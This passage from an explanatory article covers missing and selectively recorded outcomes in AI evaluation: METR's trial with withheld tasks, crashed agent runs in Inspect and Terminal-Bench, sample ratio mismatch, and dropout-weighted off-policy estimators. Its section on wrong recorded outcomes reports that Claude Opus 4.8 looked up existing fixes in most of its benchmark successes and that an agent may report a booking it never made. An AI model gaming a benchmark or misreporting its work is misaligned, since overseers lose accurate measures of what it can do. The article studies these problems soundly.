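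In this study, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the true effect because 30% to 50% of the developers said in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks, as they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers refused to take part.

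Just a few such tasks can hide a large effect. A developer might have ten tasks, eight that take five hours with or without AI and two that take two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total by 45%, from 80 hours to 44. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show no effect.

Random assignment makes the comparison valid for the tasks developers submitted, so METR's estimate could be right for those tasks and still far too low for the developers' work as a whole. Developers withheld other tasks because of the difference they expected between two outcomes, the time with AI and the time without. Those tasks never entered the log, so weights computed from it can't correct for their absence.

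Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had submitted when METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. The log includes the description and assignment of each unfinished task, but not the time it would have taken. Because these times go missing after random assignment, the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer comparable. If developers gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the recorded times without AI are too short, and AI again looks less useful than it is. METR judged this problem less severe than the withheld tasks.

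The evidence for selection on the outcome is unusually direct here because the developers who withheld tasks described what they did and why. But it gives little indication of the size of the bias, since METR knows roughly how many developers withheld tasks, but not how many tasks they withheld or how much time AI would have saved on them. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and that the bias is limited because the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers more selective, so the change since the first study doesn't come only from better AI tools.

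*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. It gives observed effects and hypothetical missing effects equal weight, sets the missing ones deliberately high, and obtains a speed-up of 20%. This sensitivity analysis tests only one setting, and the author does not present 20% as a best guess. The true speed-up could be higher still if the developers who refused to take part gain the most from AI.

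METR is considering other designs. In one, it would assign developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. In another, each developer would do either all tasks with AI or all without. The second design would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to join, which is another form of selection.

### Crashed and timed-out agent runs

When a company tests an AI agent, a run can end without a result, even though no user has to leave a rating. The tester must then either count the run as a failure or leave it out. Inspect, a software framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models, has explicit rules for this.

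UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test runs. The model answers correctly in the first and incorrectly in the second. In the third, the scoring software breaks, and in the fourth, a second model that grades the answer returns a verdict that Inspect can't read. The reported accuracy is 1/2 because only the first two runs count. If the third run had instead crashed while the model was still working, and the tester had set Inspect to score such runs anyway, it would probably have counted as a failure, making the accuracy 1/3.

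Two further pages, UK AISI's *Handling Errors* and UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, cover runs that stop early. By default, a software error halts the entire evaluation. If the tester chooses to tolerate errors, Inspect treats the different endings as follows:

| What happened | What Inspect does by default | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer or wrong format | Scores the answer | Failure |
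| Model refused | Scores whatever the agent produced | Normally a failure |
| Run reached a time, message or token limit | Scores whatever the agent produced | Nearly always a failure |
| Software error | Gives no score | Left out |
| Unreadable verdict from the grader | Gives no score | Left out |

These are sensible defaults, but the same mistake by an agent can either count as a failure or be left out of the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, fails in 30, and in the other 10 starts a process that never finishes. If a time limit stops those 10 runs, they count as failures and the score is 60%. If the process uses up the memory first and crashes the runs, they are excluded and the score is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The second figure is a complete-case estimate, and it is right only if the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others.

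Testers can have Inspect repeat a run that crashed. UK AISI warns that this can distort results, because inputs that trigger a bug get extra attempts. Why the runs crash determines whether this distortion is worse than the one from leaving crashed runs out. For example, an agent might solve 80% of its runs on a task that never crashes, and 20% of the runs that finish on a task that crashes half the time. With equal numbers of runs on each task, the score is 0.60 if the tester leaves out the crashed runs, 0.45 if the tester counts them as failures, and 0.50 if the tester repeats each one until it finishes.

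Repeating runs has the same effect here as giving each finished run of the second task a recording weight of 2, and it relies on the same assumption, that a task's finished runs are representative of its crashed ones. This is reasonable if a network fault caused the crash, but much less so if the agent's own choices did, because a repeat then gives the agent another chance to choose better. UK AISI advises testers to check whether the results of repeated runs differ from the rest.

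Missing verdicts can also disappear from the summary. If a tester runs a question twice and one of the grader's verdicts is unreadable, Inspect by default scores the question on the other verdict alone. If that verdict is a success, the question scores 1, and the summary reports no unscored questions. The individual records still contain the gap, so a tester who suspects a problem can count missing verdicts there.

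Testers can investigate whether crashed runs would have succeeded by running the same task again under different conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) describes such a study on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same model on the same tasks under six settings, ranging from a strict limit at the recommended amounts to no limit.

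| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | Nearly +4 points |

Tripling the resources removed most of the errors but barely changed the success rate. Anthropic concluded that most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. If so, crashes depend on the outcome, and leaving out crashed runs makes a score too high. For an agent that solves 50% of all attempts, excluding 5.8% that would have failed raises the score to about 53%. The evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is suggestive but not decisive, because if half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded, the success rate would have risen by just under 2 points, and Anthropic puts ordinary sampling error at 1 to 2 points.

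Between triple resources and no limit, however, the success rate rose by more than the error rate fell. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 points of the nearly 4-point rise. The rest must come from agents doing things they couldn't do before, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. Those gains reflect a change in the policy value itself rather than recovered missing outcomes, because the limit affects how well the agent can perform. A developer therefore has to decide which limit matches the conditions in which people will use the agent.

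Crashes also depend on the agent's approach. On one statistical task in Terminal-Bench, some models first installed a standard set of data-science packages, which exhausted the memory under tight limits before they attempted a solution. The task can also be solved by writing the mathematics from scratch. Leaving out crashed runs would favour the models that installed the packages. Counting those runs as failures would be fair if the deployed agent will face the same memory limit, but too harsh otherwise.

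The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another set of coding problems. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found a success rate 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It attributes the smaller effect to the tasks needing fewer resources. It advises distrusting differences of less than 3 points between models on a leaderboard unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

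Terminal-Bench has since revised 28 tasks in a May 2026 update (Terminal-Bench, 2026). According to Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to the work, eight of them had allowed so little time, memory or processing power that even the reference solutions could not finish consistently. A recorded failure on one of these tasks therefore revealed little about a model's ability. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the limits and now allows eight hours for every task. Leading models rarely run out of time, and most remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the permitted length.

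Those errors still affect some models more than others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached the time or length limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers note that a setting that permits longer answers, which they had not turned on, might have helped. Some of the gap between the two models could therefore come from the test's settings, and readers can use the published error types to start investigating this.

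Sometimes testers drop whole problems instead of single runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, notes that infrastructure trouble led OpenAI to test its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The missing 4.6% could move a score by a few points at most. For example, a model that solved 70% of the 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500. That range is narrow compared with those for user ratings, but it is wide enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

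Analysts usually know more about why an outcome is missing when a run crashed than when a user left no rating. The log of a crashed run usually contains the task, the agent's steps and the error message, which may well explain most of the selection. If they don't, the tester can rerun the task with more memory, which is far easier than getting a rating from a user who has left.

### Data loss that differs between two versions

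Companies that run experiments on websites have a simple check for one kind of selective loss. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product. If it assigns half of the users to each version, the log should contain about equal numbers of users from the two groups. Fabijan and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, call a departure from the planned split a *sample ratio mismatch* and treat it as a sign of many kinds of faults in the data.

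These mismatches are common. Microsoft found them in about 6% of its A/B tests. At LinkedIn, they once affected about 10% of tests that analyse only users who met some condition. Lukas Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that both companies had spent several years fixing the causes, so the figures may not represent other companies. The figures also don't measure the share of tests with selective recording, since Vermeer's *Taxonomy Of Causes* lists errors in how the software assigns users to versions as another cause of mismatches.

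Missing data can look like an improvement. Suppose two versions of an assistant each have 10,000 users and succeed 60% of the time, but a bug in the new version stops 10% of its failed sessions from sending any record. Its log then holds 6,000 successes and 3,600 failures, a success rate of 62.5%. The developer can detect the problem by comparing the total number of records from each version. If both versions had sent all their records, a split at least as uneven as 10,000 to 9,600 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

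Equal totals don't show that the data are sound. If the old version lost 400 successes and the new one lost 400 failures, each log would have 9,600 entries, but the success rates would be 58.3% and 62.5%. The check detects only a difference in how many sessions each version loses, not whether those sessions were successes or failures. To judge that, the developer has to find the fault. A bug that drops records from one type of phone shows up in the logged variables if some sessions on that phone are still recorded, but a crash that happens only when an answer goes wrong depends on the outcome.

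The same check is useful outside website testing. In METR's trial, comparing the number of finished tasks in the two conditions could reveal that developers were abandoning tasks when they couldn't use AI, but it would miss the tasks that developers withheld before METR assigned them. In the Airbnb experiment, the two groups contained 328,266 and 326,602 listings. If Airbnb aimed for equal groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, so the totals offer little reason to suspect a fault.

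### Outcomes that are recorded but wrong

Weighting changes how much each recorded outcome counts, but it can't correct the outcome itself. Even a log with no gaps can mislead if R measures something other than what the developer cares about. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. A complete log of the agent's reports could therefore be wrong in every row.

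Coding benchmarks have had this problem on a large scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, after an audit, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Results on a broken task are recorded like any others, so neither a recording weight nor a doubly robust estimator would help, and the task has to be repaired or removed.

A recorded success can also come from the wrong method. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used an agent to audit runs on the same benchmark and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor hid the code's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

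Opus 4.8 still solved 73% of the problems when it couldn't look up the answers, so it was evidently able to solve most of them itself. Cursor could learn this only by running the tests again. Treating every looked-up fix in the original run as a failure would be a poor correction, because it would reduce the model's score to about 32%.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish changes to the task or the agent's resources, which require new runs, from changes to the grading, which only require testers to grade the old runs again. So if the grading was at fault and the tester kept the agent's work, a wrong outcome can be easier to correct than a missing one.

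On platforms, the two problems often occur together. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses a separate experiment in which Airbnb hid each review until both host and guest had posted theirs. This lowered ratings by reducing retaliation and the exchange of favours, and it also led more people to write reviews. An analyst who saw only the lower average could not tell how much of the change came from franker reviews and how much from new reviewers, and a recording weight could correct only for the change due to new reviewers.

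The coupon experiment had the opposite trade-off. It filled some of the gaps in Airbnb's log, but the added ratings were less accurate measures of guests' experiences. Fradkin and Holtz found that a paid review tended to reflect a worse stay than an unpaid review with the same number of stars.

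## Users and agents that stop partway through an interaction

An assistant makes many decisions during a long task. If the user leaves halfway, the log contains the early outcomes but not the later ones. Treating the session as a single decision with a missing outcome discards everything the log recorded before the user left. Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from the results of their actions, offers estimators that use every recorded step, and sometimes these need no recording weights.

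### Values over many steps

The *state*, X_t, is the context at step t of a multi-step interaction. For a coding agent, it might include the request, the agent's changes so far and the latest error message. The agent takes an action, A_t, which leads to an outcome, R_t, and a new state, X_{t+1}. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later outcomes less weight, so the total for a session is R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …. The policy value V(π) is the average of this total when the agent follows policy π.

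The *value function* v(x) is the average discounted total from state x onwards. Q(x,a) is the same average if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. So v(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) Q(x,a), and V(π) is the average of v over the states in which sessions start. The *Bellman equation* links each step to the next:

Q(x,a) = E[ R_t + γ v(X_{t+1}) | X_t = x, A_t = a ]

An action's value is its immediate outcome plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For example, if an agent scores 1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, each action has a value of 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

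*Dropout* is an exit that causes monotone missingness. Let O_t be 1 if the log contains R_t and X_{t+1}, and 0 otherwise. If a user leaves right after action A_t, O_t and all later values of O are 0. The *staying probability* e_t is the one-step recording probability, the chance that O_t is 1 in a session still running when the agent took action A_t.

A session that finishes its task has no later outcomes to miss, so the value of its last state is 0. If a time limit ends the session first, the agent could have continued, so the estimator should use the estimated value of the last state instead. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, calls the first kind of ending *termination* and the second *truncation*. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also recommends using the estimated value after any stop whose cause lies outside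 the task.

For the agent that scores 1 at every step, counting all scores after a ten-step limit as 0 would give a value of 6.5 instead of 10. But if the deployed agent will face the same limit, the limit is part of the task, and the state has to include the time remaining.

### Weighting whole sessions

The weighting used for single decisions also works for whole sessions, but the weights can grow quickly with the number of steps. The log contains a session's total only if the session ran to its end, so the recording weight is the inverse of the probability of staying through every step, 1/(e_1 · e_2 · … · e_T). If 90% of running sessions survive each step, 12% complete 20 steps, and each of those has a weight of 8.2. If 80% survive each step, only about 1% complete 20 steps, and the weight is 87. In a log of 1,000 sessions, the estimate would then depend on about 12 of them.

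Policy weights multiply in the same way and can increase variance far more. Suppose the logging policy picks between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at every step, and the target policy reverses them. Each step's policy weight is then 0.25 or 4. A formula in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives the variance of the product over T steps as 3.25^T − 1, or about 17 billion for 20 steps. Self-normalising the weights does not remove this exponential growth.

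A developer may not notice the problem in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the exact variance of such a product is 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated sessions was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance is about 80,000 times higher. Nearly all the variance comes from sessions too rare to appear in the sample.

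Weighting each step's outcome separately keeps some of the data from sessions that stop early. The outcome of step 5 only requires a session to last five steps, so at a staying probability of 0.9 per step its weight is 1.7. This often makes the estimate more precise, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives small examples with policy weights in which weighting each step separately increases the variance.

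Medical statisticians use products of staying probabilities in research on *treatment regimes*, rules that pick a patient's next treatment from their history. In *Ascertaining properties of weighting in the estimation of optimal treatment regimes*, Dong, Laber and colleagues (2020) assume that dropout is missing at random. They use logistic regression to estimate the chance of leaving at each stage, and weight the data from each stage by the inverse probability of having stayed that long.

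Simulated two-stage trials with 1,000 patients and 35% or 65% missingness compared the weighted methods with multiple imputation, which fills in missing values several times from a statistical model. The weighted methods generally led to better treatment rules when each stage had many patient variables. A doubly robust version improved on plain weighting in some of the tests with a wrong dropout model. Its outcome model was also wrong in those tests, so they do not test its double robustness. The trials had only two stages, so they also provide little evidence about interactions of 20 steps.

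A similar weight applies when the outcome is a length of time, such as how long a customer stays, and the log ends before some customers have left. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, prove that treating the end of the record as the departure time makes the estimate too low. Suppose 60% of customers are still active after 90 days, but the log covers only 70% of customers for that long. The naive estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, and dividing by 0.7 gives the correct 60%.

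This correction assumes that, for a given context and action, when the record ends is unrelated to how long the user would have stayed. Kubota and colleagues also offer a doubly robust estimator, which tolerates an error in either the action probabilities or the outcome model but still requires the correct probability of being in the log.

### One weight per step

Wang and colleagues avoid the product by estimating Q from the Bellman equation. Let δ_t be the error in that equation for a single step:

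δ_t = R_t + γ v(X_{t+1}) − Q(X_t, A_t)

With the true Q, δ_t has a mean of zero for every state and action. The estimator looks for the Q that comes closest to this in the log, by solving

Σ_i Σ_t (O_t / e_t) · f(X_t, A_t) · δ_t = 0

for a set of chosen functions f of the state and action. Wang and colleagues also build Q itself from these functions, which turns the problem into a linear regression. The target policy enters only through v, so the method needs no policy weights, although the log must still contain enough examples of the actions that π would take.

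To see why one step's weight is enough, take a session that is still running at step t, so that O_{t−1} is 1. Hold everything up to and including R_t and X_{t+1} fixed. If e_t is correct, the mean of O_t/e_t is 1, so

E[ (O_t / e_t) · f · δ_t ] = E[ O_{t−1} · f · δ_t ] = 0

The second equality uses the *Markov property*, meaning that once the current state and action are fixed, earlier events don't affect what happens next. Whether a session survived to step t depends on earlier events, so δ_t still has a mean of zero in every state among the survivors. The equation holds for each state separately, so it doesn't matter if the survivors are in an unusual mix of states. With a staying probability of 0.8, a recorded step gets a weight of 1.25 whether it is the first or the twentieth.

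This reduction depends on the Markov property. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that without it, even the lowest achievable variance generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### When recorded steps need no weights

Let H_t be everything the log contains up to and including action A_t. If dropout is missing at random given H_t, the complete-case estimate, which gives every recorded step the same weight, is consistent, as Wang and colleagues prove. The core of the proof is short:

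E[ O_t · f · δ_t ] = E[ E(O_t | H_t) · f · E(δ_t | H_t) ] = 0

Missingness at random allows the split into two means. The Markov property and the Bellman equation make the second mean zero, so the true Q still solves the equation when the developer uses only recorded steps. The full proof requires technical conditions, such as bounded outcomes and functions f that can approximate Q closely. Wang and colleagues extend the result to estimators that weight each step by how much more often the target policy would visit that state and take that action.

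The result does not cover plain averages. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 two-step tasks, with no discounting. The first step succeeds in half the tasks, and a failure produces an error message that the log records. The second step succeeds in 80% of tasks after a success and 20% after an error, so the average number of successful steps per task is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.00. Users stay to see the second outcome in 90% of tasks after a success and 30% after an error. These rates do not depend on whether the second step succeeds.

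The log then contains 450 complete sessions that began with a success and 150 that began with an error. The first group has 810 successful steps in total, and the second has 30.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of complete sessions | (810 + 30) / 600 | 1.40 |
| Average recorded outcome at each step, added up | 500/1,000 + 390/600 | 1.15 |
| Complete sessions with recording weights | (810/0.9 + 30/0.3) / 1,000 | 1.00 |
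| Bellman equation without weights | 0.5 + 0.5 × 360/450 + 0.5 × 30/150 | 1.00 |

The first two methods give wrong estimates because sessions that started well are more likely to continue. The Bellman equation needs no weights because it estimates the second step's success rate separately after a first-step success and after a first-step error. It then applies these rates to all 1,000 sessions, including those users abandoned.

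This works only if the state is complete. If the state left out the result of the first step, the estimator would use the recorded success rate of 0.65 for every second step and give 1.15. User traits missing from the log cause the same problem. For example, experienced users may persist longer and also succeed more often. They would then make up a growing share of the users at later steps, and the state would not include this change.

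### Exits that depend on the missing outcome

*Informative dropout* is an early exit whose probability depends on outcomes that the exit leaves unrecorded. O_t and δ_t are then correlated even given H_t, so the mean of their product no longer equals the product of their means. In the two-step example, suppose instead that the second outcome is recorded for 50% of successes and 90% of failures, perhaps because many users close the window once they see that the code works. The recorded success rates at the second step are then 0.69 after a success and 0.12 after an error, and the unweighted Bellman estimate is 0.91 instead of 1.00. Weighting each recorded second-step success by 2 and each failure by 1.11 restores the estimate to 1.00.

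Small errors of this kind add up over a long interaction. If dropout makes the average outcome look 0.06 lower in every state, the estimated value is too low by 0.06/(1 − γ), or 0.6 when γ is 0.9.

Wang and colleagues prove that correct weights make the estimate consistent. The proof requires a correct model of the chance of leaving, in addition to the assumptions needed when the data are complete. They let this chance depend on the session's history, including the outcome and state that the exit leaves unrecorded, following Diggle and Kenward's 1994 paper on informative dropout. They estimate it using a shadow variable, which is a logged variable related to the outcome but unrelated to staying once the outcome and the other variables are fixed.

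The probability of staying must also be above some fixed positive number. This condition, a form of positivity, would fail if every user left as soon as the assistant solved their problem.

Finally, the chance of leaving at a given step can depend on the past only through the current state, action, outcome and next state. For example, if users tend to leave after their third error, the state has to include the number of errors so far. Wang and colleagues recommend adding such information to the state whenever several past steps might matter.

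The same weights apply if the log contains R_t but not X_{t+1}, because the Bellman equation requires both. If users leave after seeing a state but before the next action, the complete-case estimate remains consistent as long as leaving depends only on that state and not on the action that would have followed.

Missing states can bias an estimate even when every outcome is recorded. Sun, Fu and Su (2023), in *Weighted Q-learning for optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates*, study medical records in which vital signs are more likely to be missing for healthier patients, because staff monitor sicker patients more closely. Without the vital signs, an analyst can't calculate the value of the next state, so that value is missing for reasons related to its size. Analyzing only the complete cases still gives consistent results at the final stage, which has no next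 state, but may not at earlier stages. Sun and colleagues use weights to correct the estimates at those earlier stages.

### A simulation with a known answer

Wang and colleagues tested their estimator in a simulation where they could calculate the true value. The state is two numbers, the logging policy picks between two actions by coin flip, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Nobody leaves in the first two steps. After that, the chance of leaving is roughly one in ten when the outcome is 0 and about twice as high when it is 3, so good outcomes are more likely to be missing from the log. In a second version, leaving depends on the previous outcome, which is in the log, so the missing outcomes are missing at random.

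They ran each setting 250 times with sessions of up to ten steps. Coverage is the share of runs in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| Sessions | Leaving depends on | Estimate | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Previous outcome | Unweighted | −0.028 | 0.972 |
| 500 | Missing outcome | Unweighted | −0.598 | 0.904 |
| 500 | Missing outcome | Weighted | −0.016 | 0.976 |
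| 1,000 | Previous outcome | Unweighted | −0.029 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | Missing outcome | Unweighted | −0.614 | 0.820 |
| 1,000 | Missing outcome | Weighted | −0.023 | 0.940 |

The weighted rows use a fully parametric exit model. A more flexible version did about as well, with biases of 0.015 and 0.003. With 250 runs, chance can easily shift the average error by 0.05 and the coverage by one or two percentage points, so all the weighted results are consistent with no bias and 95% coverage.

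Weighting reduced precision only slightly. With 500 sessions, the standard error was 0.60 when nobody dropped out, 0.82 with dropout and no weights, and 0.85 with dropout and weights, so most of the lost precision came from the missing steps. When Wang and colleagues halved the effect of the outcome on leaving, the unweighted bias also fell by about half, to between −0.25 and −0.32.

Under their theorem, the estimate is consistent as either the number of sessions or their length grows, but longer sessions help less when users keep leaving. With 500 sessions, going from 10 to 25 steps reduced the standard error by 31% when there was no dropout. With informative dropout and inverse-probability weights, the reduction was only 11%, because few sessions lasted long enough to reach the extra steps.

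The simulation confirms that the mathematics works in logs of moderate size. It doesn't show how the method performs with a wrong exit model, because Wang and colleagues chose the exit rule and knew which variable was a valid shadow variable.

Wei and colleagues got worse results when they adapted the method to logs in which some outcomes go missing while the session continues. In their simulations, the adapted estimator's error stopped shrinking as the log grew. Their recording model uses a predicted outcome in place of the actual one, so its weights are probably wrong however large the log is. The result is therefore a reason to worry about wrong recording models, not evidence that the original method fails under its own conditions.

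### Intensive-care records

Wang and colleagues also used hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records cover the first 48 hours in four-hour steps. The action at each step is to give intravenous fluids only, drugs that raise blood pressure, or neither. The outcome reflects changes in organ function and blood lactate. The logging policy is a model of the doctors' choices, and the other policies come from DQN, Dueling DQN and BCQ algorithms.

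About 72% of the trajectories are incomplete, mostly because patients left intensive care early. Wang and colleagues excluded the few patients who died within the 48 hours. The table also includes a test in which they took 4,490 complete trajectories and deleted the later steps from some of them.

| Policy | Real dropout, unweighted | Real dropout, weighted | Full data | Artificial dropout, unweighted | Artificial dropout, weighted |
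|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 2.356 | 2.377 | 1.075 | 0.504 | 0.988 |
| DQN | 4.459 | 4.542 | 2.160 | 1.437 | 2.227 |
| Dueling DQN | 4.823 | 4.925 | 2.368 | 1.672 | 2.450 |
| BCQ | 5.002 | 5.115 | 2.085 | 1.403 | 2.147 |

With real dropout, weighting changed the estimates by at most 0.11, less than a fifth of their standard errors. The change can be this small even though 72% of trajectories are incomplete, because each step loses a smaller share of outcomes. For example, if 10% of the remaining patients left at each of the twelve steps, 72% would leave before the end, but the log would still contain outcomes for 90% of the patients present at each step.

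The small change could mean that early discharge depends little on the missing outcome given the recorded state, or that the exit model missed a real dependence. We can't tell which from the records. All four weighted estimates are higher than the unweighted ones, which is consistent with patients leaving early because they are recovering. But the four estimates come from the same patients and the same exit model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

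The test with artificial dropout is more informative because its estimates can be checked against the full data. Under the deletion rule, a patient whose heart rate, breathing and oxygen supply were within set limits had a 31% chance of leaving if they would be almost fully alert at the next step, and a 9% chance otherwise. Weighting removed 85% to 91% of the resulting error. The unweighted estimates already ranked the four policies correctly, so weighting did not change their order.

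The method worked well in this test even though the patients' states and outcomes are real and so probably satisfy the Markov property only approximately. But the exit model used the same variables and cut-offs as the deletion rule. In practice, a developer would not know the correct form of the model. The results also come from one artificially incomplete data set, so some of the close match could be luck.

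The table also suggests that analysing only the complete trajectories would be misleading. The estimated value of the logging policy is 1.08 from those trajectories, but about 2.36 from the recorded steps of all patients. The patients who stayed for the full 48 hours were probably sicker than those who left.

### Long conversations with a language model

For an AI assistant, a complete state may be the hardest condition to satisfy. A full transcript shows what the assistant and the user wrote, but not how patient the user is or what they thought of the last answer. Nearly every transcript is also unique, so a developer has to summarise it before estimating anything. Wang and colleagues' regression can handle only a limited number of state variables. They also show how to add the same weights to *fitted Q-evaluation*, which estimates Q in repeated rounds and can use more flexible models, such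 as neural networks. However, their theorems do not cover that version.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) compares rules for when a health coach built on a language model should use tools such as web search. It uses logs from seven students, who rated 280 of the coach's 350 turns. To estimate satisfaction, it combines policy weights, an outcome model and weights for the chance that a user rated a turn.

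The study treated each turn as a separate decision and does not claim that its estimates are unbiased for whole conversations. The estimates can therefore indicate whether using a tool improves the current turn, but not whether it keeps users from leaving or improves later turns.

Dropout can also complicate comparisons over time. In this study, the average rating fell from 4.36 stars in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn onwards. The coach may get worse as conversations grow longer, but the mix of users may also have changed by the later turns. Users with more confidence in their own abilities gave higher ratings, averaging 4.3 compared with 3.9 for the others, and tended to have shorter conversations. Differences between users explained less than 2% of the variation in ratings, so the changing mix probably explains little of the decline, though seven users are too few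 to be sure. Comparing early and late turns within the same long conversations would remove the effect of the changing mix but leave out everyone who quit early because of a bad answer.

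## Whether leaving is missing data or a result

Weighting for dropout estimates the value a policy would have had if nobody had left, which Wang and colleagues state as their goal. This is sensible when exits have nothing to do with the policy, as when a study ends before some users have finished. But if users leave because of what the assistant does, the weights remove one of the policy's effects from its estimated value.

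### Two assistants and four answers

Suppose a developer tries two assistants on 1,000 users each. With assistant A, 200 users leave early, and 640 of the 800 who stay succeed. Half of those who left would have succeeded if they had stayed. With assistant B, nobody leaves and 700 users succeed.

| Target | Calculation for A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate had everyone stayed | (640 + 100) / 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
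| Leaving counts as failure | 640 / 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Leaving counts as success | (640 + 200) / 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Success rate while people remain | 640 / 800 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Assistant B scores higher only if leaving counts as failure. Earlier sections treated two of these calculations as mistakes: filling blanks with zero, which gives 0.64, and the complete-case estimate, which is 0.80. Both are biased if the developer wants 0.74, but filling blanks with zero is correct if leaving counts as failure, and the complete-case estimate is correct if the developer wants the value only among interactions with recorded outcomes.

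Drug trials have the same problem when patients stop treatment or die. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets shared standards for such trials, addressed it in a guideline known as E9(R1), ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). An *estimand* is a precise description of the quantity a trial should estimate. An *intercurrent event* is something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. The guideline describes five strategies for such events:

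- **Hypothetical:** use the outcome as it would have been without the event.
- **Composite:** make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting it as a failure.
- **While on treatment:** use only what happened before the event.
- **Principal stratum:** study only people who would not have the event, or only people who would.
- **Treatment policy:** use the eventual outcome whether or not the event happens.

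For an AI assistant, the treatment-policy strategy would mean checking whether users eventually finished their task, even with another tool. If 120 of the 200 users who left assistant A eventually finished, A's value would be 0.76, though part of that value would be due to the other tool.

ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. A patient who stops taking a drug has had an intercurrent event, while one who withdraws from the study leaves missing data. Similarly, a user might give up on an assistant, or keep using it but stop sharing data. The log looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to record the reason some other way. ICH gives the example of a patient listed as "loss to follow-up" who had stopped treatment because it wasn't working.

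### The value had everyone stayed

Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett (2021), in *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials*, treat the event as a second, non-randomised treatment to explain what the hypothetical strategy requires. Applied to an assistant, the target is the average outcome if the developer could set both the assistant's action and whether the user stays. Dividing observed outcomes by the probability of staying estimates this average if positivity holds and the log contains everything that affects both leaving and the outcome. They also show that common missing-data estimators have numerically identical counterparts in causal inference.

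Another condition is that "staying" has a clear meaning. A developer could keep frustrated users by paying them or by giving them better answers. If 30% of the leavers would succeed when paid to stay and 90% would succeed with better answers, A's value is 0.70 with payment and 0.82 with better answers. The higher figure also describes an improved assistant rather than A. ICH says that an effect "if all subjects had been able to continue" is not well defined until someone explains how they would have continued.

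*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) makes a related distinction for *competing events*, which prevent the event of interest. If the analyst treats a competing event as censoring, a comparison of risks measures the treatment's direct effect, excluding any effect through the competing event. Otherwise, it measures the total effect. By analogy, choosing A over B has a direct effect of +0.04 on success and a total effect of −0.06 if users who leave count as failures. A developer who picks A for its 0.74 will find that only 64% of users succeed with it.

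ICH lets a trial use different strategies for different events. If 100 of A's users left because of a network fault that won't occur after launch, the developer could use the hypothetical strategy for them and count the other 100 who left as failures. If half of the users affected by the fault would have succeeded, A's value is 0.69, just below B's. The same reasoning applies to crashed agent runs, which may be caused by the test equipment or the agent.

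### Scoring an exit as a penalty

With a composite outcome, the developer gives each exit a score, c, and A's value becomes

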